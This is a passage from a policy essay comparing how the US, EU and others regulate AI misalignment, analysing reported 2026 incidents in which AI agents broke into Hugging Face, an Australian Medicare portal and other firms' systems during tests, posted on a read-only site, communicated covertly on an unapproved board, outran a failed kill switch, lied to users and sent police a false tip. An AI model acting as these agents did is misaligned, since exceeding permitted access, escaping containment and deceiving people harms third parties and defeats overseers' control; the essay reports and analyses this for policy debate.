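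Even a match in every case would not have proved much. Suppose the agency's history made no difference, and each government had a one-in-three chance of starting with a risk that matched it. The chance of at least two matches among four governments would still be 33 in 81, or about 41%. Four matches would be much stronger evidence, since the chance of that is 1 in 81, but this calculation assumes that the governments decided independently.

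Much of the apparent agreement on loss of control may come from a few texts and a few people. The EU took its phrase about alignment from a declaration that Britain, China and the United States had also signed. Bengio led the International AI Safety Report and helped chair the drafting of the EU's Code, and California's findings group the same risks as his report. New York and Illinois then copied California.

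The count also depends on its start date. Illinois has regulated AI in job interviews since 2020, so its first AI rules concerned neither weapons nor loss of control. And the four governments differ in their courts, industries and freedom of speech, any of which could affect what they regulate first.

Comparisons within one government avoid some of these problems and give the inheritance argument more support. In China, the science ministry's committee and the internet regulator started with different risks. In the United States, the 2024 memorandum assigned testing AI for nuclear risks to the nuclear agency and testing it for cyber risks to the NSA. In both countries, though, most of the work on loss of control went to bodies that could not compel developers to do anything. The EU's AI Office can compel developers, but it needed a new law to get that power.

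## What the autonomous-agent incidents of 2026 show

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers without instructions to do so. Several AI companies also began asking for regulation, while the public bodies that might have responded stayed largely the same. Two of the three conditions that might have held back rules on misalignment therefore changed within a few months, which makes the period a rough test of the three explanations.

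If officials were waiting for proof, rules on misalignment should now start to catch up with those on misuse, probably beginning with duties to report incidents, which need the least evidence to justify. If lobbying was the main obstacle, binding rules should follow once large developers ask for them and resemble what those developers want. If the inheritance argument is right, existing agencies should treat the incidents as ordinary hacking, and firm action should come first from governments that already have a body responsible for loss of control, while lawmakers elsewhere argue about who should be in charge.

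### The incidents

In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, apparently to improve their results. They reached its internal production systems, but Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that other customer-facing models and datasets were unaffected. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI acknowledged later that month that its agents were responsible.

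In June, an OpenAI agent broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI waited a month after discovering the break-in before telling the Australian government, and then wrote to a general public inbox. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the break-in public on 23 September, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026).

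Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems during an outside laboratory's test. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports Google's explanation that the model had treated its actions as within the scope of the test. Google disclosed the incident publicly in September, nearly two months later, after the Wall Street Journal asked for comment.

There were many smaller cases. After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three in which its models had entered real organisations' systems. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* reports that in May, thousands of OpenAI agents had posted about 18,000 messages on a German website for programmers that they had permission only to read. Fladgate mentions an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands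 of incidents in which agents had exceeded acceptable bounds. On 20 September an automated kill switch failed, and a model ran for more than two hours until engineers stopped it by hand.

All of these fit the definition of misalignment, since neither developer nor user intended what the agents did. But a sceptic could describe some of them as bad engineering, because the developers had told the models to hack something and then failed to seal the test environment. The tens of thousands of incidents also probably include many trivial ones.

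Still, this was much better evidence than anything officials had in 2023. The blackmail experiment on Claude Opus 4 took place in an invented company, so critics could ask whether it resembled real work. Hugging Face and the Medicare portal were real, and nobody had written them into a scenario. But the incidents caused no known deaths or enormous losses, so they did not amount to a disaster.

### American law and the missing intruder

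The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation or beyond their authorisation. Fischer and Presta point out that when an AI system acts by itself, no party is clearly responsible. OpenAI's staff intended their agents to attack targets inside a test, not Hugging Face. A court can't convict the agents. An engineer who secured the test badly may have been careless, but carelessness alone doesn't meet the Act's requirement of intent.

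The Gemini case would be difficult even with a human hacker. A security consultant who entered the wrong company's network because he thought it was part of the job could argue that he never meant to enter without permission. Victims can also sue under the Act, but they too must show a violation. They could instead sue for ordinary negligence, which does not depend on intent, but there is little point in suing over a break-in that cost almost nothing.

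Data-breach laws are no more useful. Every American state requires organisations to report leaks of personal data, but most of the reported break-ins exposed no such data. The duty to report also generally falls on the organisation that held the data, so it would apply to the victim before it applied to the AI developer.

The state laws on frontier AI explicitly name loss of control. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York and Illinois will allow 72 hours from the start of 2027, with essentially the same definition. California counts loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, and none of the three break-ins appears to have hurt anyone.

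A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can count even if nobody is injured, provided the deception demonstrates a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face attack might qualify. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, investigated the attack and found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating on an unapproved message board. Whether that amounts to deceiving OpenAI is debatable. Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far "has clearly met that bar".

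The laws thus list misalignment as a danger but miss most of its early signs. Aviation has long dealt with the same problem by collecting reports of near misses, because two aircraft that almost collide reveal much the same fault as two that do. A legislature that wanted evidence about misalignment would collect such reports too, but California's definition covers only events that have already caused the sort of harm the evidence is supposed to help prevent.

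### The AI Office's investigation

The European Union had much the same evidence and an office with the power to act on it. Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026) quotes a European Commission official as saying that both companies had briefed the Commission before they publicly disclosed the hacks. On 31 July the Commission announced 38 more staff for its AI Office, according to Associated Press' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). The Office's enforcement powers took effect two days later.

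On 29 August the European Commission sent its first formal requests for information under the EU AI Act. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, in one set it asked developers about the security of their models, outside evaluations, and monitoring after release.

By mid-October the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the break-ins, according to Bertuzzi (2026), *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* adds that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, had met the Office's scientific panel, which includes Yoshua Bengio, on 9 October and that the Office followed the panel's advice. "Investigation" may be a strong word. The Office had judged the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient and asked for more, but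 according to Hardwareluxx it had found no breach and imposed no penalty.

The AI Act may not have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack. The Act requires developers of the most capable models to report "serious incidents", which it defines by results such as death, injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violation of fundamental rights or serious harm to property. The attack arguably caused none of these. Commission guidance also counts cybersecurity breaches, but the guidance isn't binding. OpenAI did report the attack. It did not report a May incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages, although Soares writes that the Act required it to.

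The other doubt comes from the Act's origins in product law. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher whom Soares interviewed, points out that the Act relies on ideas such as "placing on the market", but these agents escaped from tests. Similarly, a toy that catches fire in the manufacturer's laboratory is normally a matter for workplace inspectors, because toy-safety law protects the people who buy toys.

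The Commission says developers must manage systemic risks from the start of a model's main training run. One official quoted by Punto Informatico said, more cautiously, that the rules would not apply during testing unless the model got out and affected the EU market, as happened at Hugging Face. In The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, four members of the European Parliament argue that the current rules don't cover research and testing at all. If a court agreed with them, the category that gave Europe its advantage over the United States would not cover the best-documented cases of misalignment.

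The comparison between Brussels and Washington supports the inheritance argument, with some reservations. Within three months of the first disclosures, an EU office already responsible for loss of control was demanding answers. But the EU generally regulates technology companies more heavily than the United States does, and the companies it is investigating are American. The office had only about 125 staff in October and has so far only asked questions.

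Australia was in an even weaker position, because its government learned about a break-in on one of its own portals from an email that OpenAI, the company responsible, sent voluntarily. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

### What the laboratories asked for

Anthropic had asked for federal legislation before the incidents. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* names four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and AI systems that automate AI research. Its *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June 2026, would have developers test for all four and publish a summary of the results.

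Calls of this kind became more common after July. OpenAI asked for mandatory national safety rules on 9 September, according to Reuters. A few days later, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay calling for companies to slow down, for outside evaluators to have permanent access, and for coordination among laboratories and among governments. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the idea.

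The industry was not united even on slowing down, which is different from accepting a regulator. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said laboratories already had good reasons to move at a safe pace. Jensen Huang of Nvidia opposed new regulation, although he thought a laboratory that couldn't contain its experiments should close. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, suspected the companies of "moat digging", or using rules to keep out competitors, because Amodei had also asked for a limited exemption from antitrust law.

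Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October, shows what regulation the company would accept. The bill would require large developers to test their models, publish safety plans and report major incidents to the Commerce Department. Evaluators registered with the department would review each developer and would have to report an imminent danger within 72 hours.

Under Anthropic's proposed bill, the government could block a model only to prevent a foreseeable, imminent catastrophe on the scale set in California's SB 53 (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. The Commerce Department would then have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, and CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that no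 other federal body could suspend a model. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that the incidents disclosed so far had caused no harm on that scale, though the test concerns future risk.

Many safety advocates disliked the draft. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objects that evaluators could certify themselves, and that the judge would have to weigh how blocking a model might harm its developer. But he credits the draft with provisions on containment failure, the problem closest to what happened at Hugging Face. The draft would also override parts of the state laws. Anthropic promised to rewrite that section, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to rewrite part of its leaked AI bill after safety backlash* (2026).

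In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a statement by Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defending the company's draft bill. Cimino compared the power to block a model with emergency powers over workplace and chemical hazards. Mowshowitz replies that some AI accidents can't be undone, so the government should be able to stop a model first and argue in court afterwards.

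The draft bill fits poorly with the lobbying explanation. Anthropic, a leading developer, was free to write its own bill, and it gave a model evading control the same status as biological weapons and cyberattacks, while leaving out chemical and nuclear weapons. The company's interests plausibly did shape how much power the government would have. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) notes that Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, and most of the dispute over its draft concerned thresholds, courts and state law.

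### Washington's response

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of AI companies agreed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia signed it, committing to four layers of internal controls and audits. Trump called this "tremendous self-policing". The accord is voluntary, and the Associated Press reported in November that the administration had not said how it would check compliance.

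Trump also created a Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, has a role in it too. The White House said that Trump had asked his council of science advisers for a report on AI's risks.

The Federal Trade Commission was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories by the end of September, one of its officials confirmed to Reuters. But Axios reported that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, so the attack can't have prompted it.

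This response was much milder than the Commerce Department's letter of 12 June, which in effect shut down two Anthropic models over a way around Fable 5's safeguards. By late September, OpenAI's agents had entered government websites in Australia and the United States, and the White House asked for a promise. Institutional inheritance is one possible explanation for the difference. Export law could cover a product that Anthropic was selling to foreigners, but an agent that escapes from an internal test is not being sold to anyone, and running the test requires no licence.

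There are other reasons, though. Anthropic was on bad terms with the administration in June. OpenAI itself cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September, which left the government with less to block. Trump told the United Nations that month that warnings about AI safety were a "hoax". A president who believes that is unlikely to order anyone to deal with misalignment, whichever agencies he has.

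Officials did not become strict about misuse in these months either. In mid-November the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, reported that its staff had posed as attackers and obtained workable plans for a bombing and an attack on the power grid from four leading chatbots. Each took less than 12 hours. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) describes the exercise and notes that the government's testing of new models remained voluntary. Two weeks is too little time to expect a rule, but federal law lacked binding rules on misalignment that autumn partly because it had no binding rules on frontier models at all.

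### Proposals in Congress

The most detailed proposal came too early for the incidents to explain it. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft in June and introduced it as the FRONTIER Act in July. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) largely repeats California's definition of catastrophic risk, but it changes the definition of a critical safety incident so that loss of control counts even if no one is injured.

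*Congress moves at tech pace the FRONTIER Act*, an analysis of the bill, concludes that any model that breaks out of its test environment would probably trigger this clause. A developer could dispute that reading, because the bill's list of terms does not define loss of control. But OpenAI would have found it much harder to argue that the Hugging Face incident was not reportable.

More proposals followed after the summer. The leading Democrats on House committees asked five AI companies to report misalignment and safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them. The request mentions misalignment explicitly, unlike any federal duty on private developers. But Democrats were in the minority, and the companies were not obliged to agree.

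The table shows some of the main proposals and who would carry them out. Legal 500's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026) is the source for Senator Maria Cantwell's framework, and Kornbluh describes the proposals from Senator Mark Kelly, Senator-elect Adam Hamilton, and Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy.

| Proposal | Main measures relevant to misalignment | Who would be in charge |
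|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Covers loss of control and deception of the developer, with no need for injury | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would license private evaluators |
| Anthropic's draft | Incident reports; a court could block a model that evades control and poses an imminent catastrophic risk | Commerce Department |
| Cantwell framework | Enforceable safety standards, audits before release, incident reports | NIST would write the standards |
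| Kelly framework | Hazard levels and required safeguards for loss of control, cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction | NIST, national laboratories, and defence, intelligence and health agencies |
| Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy bill | Incident reports; testing before release or broad internal use | Testers assigned by the government |
| Hamilton proposal | A clear mandate for safety and security | A new agency like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission |

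Other proposals would put duties directly on companies. Under a proposal from two House members, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, the biggest AI companies would have to maintain a reliable way to shut down their most capable systems. Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would let victims sue a developer when its AI system causes harm through conduct that would be unlawful for a person. That would only partly close the gap in computer-crime law, because unlawful entry to a computer depends on intent, and a court would still have to decide what it means for a model to intend something.

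The speed and number of these proposals favour the evidence-standard explanation. Before July, few members of Congress had proposed duties aimed at loss of control, but by November several groups had. In California, Governor Newsom vetoed a bill in 2024 that required developers to be able to shut down their models. On 18 September 2026 he ordered experts to work on a "kill switch", and their report recommended requiring laboratories to prove that the switch works and letting the state order the shutdown of a dangerous model. Newsom changed his position after the evidence changed, but the attitude of several developers changed too. His successor will have to decide what to do with the report.

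### Whether misalignment is getting its own body

Most of these proposals would put the work in an existing department, usually Commerce. The FRONTIER Act comes closest to giving that work its own office, because its Under Secretary would write rules, license evaluators and deal with little besides frontier AI. Mahoney and Thelen would call this layering. Kelly's hazard levels borrow from the Energy Department's categories for nuclear sites and the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Both systems cover accidents as well as attacks, so they may suit misalignment better than export-control methods would.

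The president, by contrast, gave the subject to intelligence and defence officials. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center told the Associated Press that the choice of Clayton and Michael frames model safety as a national security matter that needs secrecy and executive discretion. The civilian testing centre kept a low profile, though it had already published research on agents that cheat.

Treating these incidents as a cybersecurity problem is partly reasonable, because they were break-ins and better isolation of test environments would have prevented many of them. But a security team that fixes the environment has dealt with how the agents got out, and may never ask why they then attacked someone. The next model might pursue a better score without breaking into anything.

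Two cases from the same autumn fall outside cybersecurity. OpenAI found in its own tests that GPT-6.1 Astra was adept at lying to users, and an AI agent sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. No computer system needed repair in either case. OpenAI itself withdrew Astra, and no federal agency was responsible for deciding whether it should.

A specialised agency would face problems of its own. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard process for testing how safely agents behave. A test of an agent that books flights might check only that it booked the right flight and miss a serious mistake along the way. Kornbluh says the Supreme Court has let the president fire the heads of most independent agencies at will, so she wants Congress to write specific duties and deadlines into the law instead of relying on a regulator's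 independence. An agency modelled on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that answered to a president who considered the danger a hoax might do little, for the same reason that the existing agencies did little.

Britain's AI Security Institute still depended on companies' cooperation. In September Anthropic decided not to submit its model Mythos 5.1 for testing before release, a first for a major model. That month a parliamentary committee recommended giving the institute a basis in statute.

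### Whether a few months is long enough to judge

Someone who favours the evidence-standard explanation can reply that laws take time. Congress acted the year after the drug poisonings of 1937, and two years after the Grand Canyon collision. In 2026 it was also out of session for the elections, from mid-October until after the vote.

The absence of a law is only weak evidence that Congress will never act. As a rough calculation, suppose Congress takes 18 months on average to respond to a disaster, with the same chance of acting in each month. About four and a half months passed between Hugging Face's disclosure and the end of November, so the chance of still having no law by then would be about 78%. If Congress were never going to act, the chance would be 100%. The absence of a law therefore favours the pessimistic view by only about 1.3 to 1. The incidents of 2026 were also much less shocking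 than either of those disasters.

The reply is weaker for the president, who doesn't need to wait for Congress. Mythos appeared in April, and by mid-June he had signed an order on cyber capabilities and his Commerce Secretary had restricted two models. He had more than twice as long after the Hugging Face incident and used it for a voluntary accord and a task force. His dislike of regulation can explain the milder response, but it didn't stop his administration from acting on cyber risk in June.

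Congress will be easier to judge in 2027. Democrats won both houses in November and take control in January, when they can issue subpoenas and set the agenda of the committees that would write any new law. Most bills will still need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump can veto them until January 2029. Bipartisan bills such as the FRONTIER Act have a better chance than most, and The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that the Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, has been drafting one on catastrophic risks with Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. If Congress passes a reporting duty that covers loss of control before settling which agency will enforce it, the evidence will have mattered more than the institutions. The best example so far of the inheritance argument would be a duty that both parties want but that stalls over which agency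 should run it.
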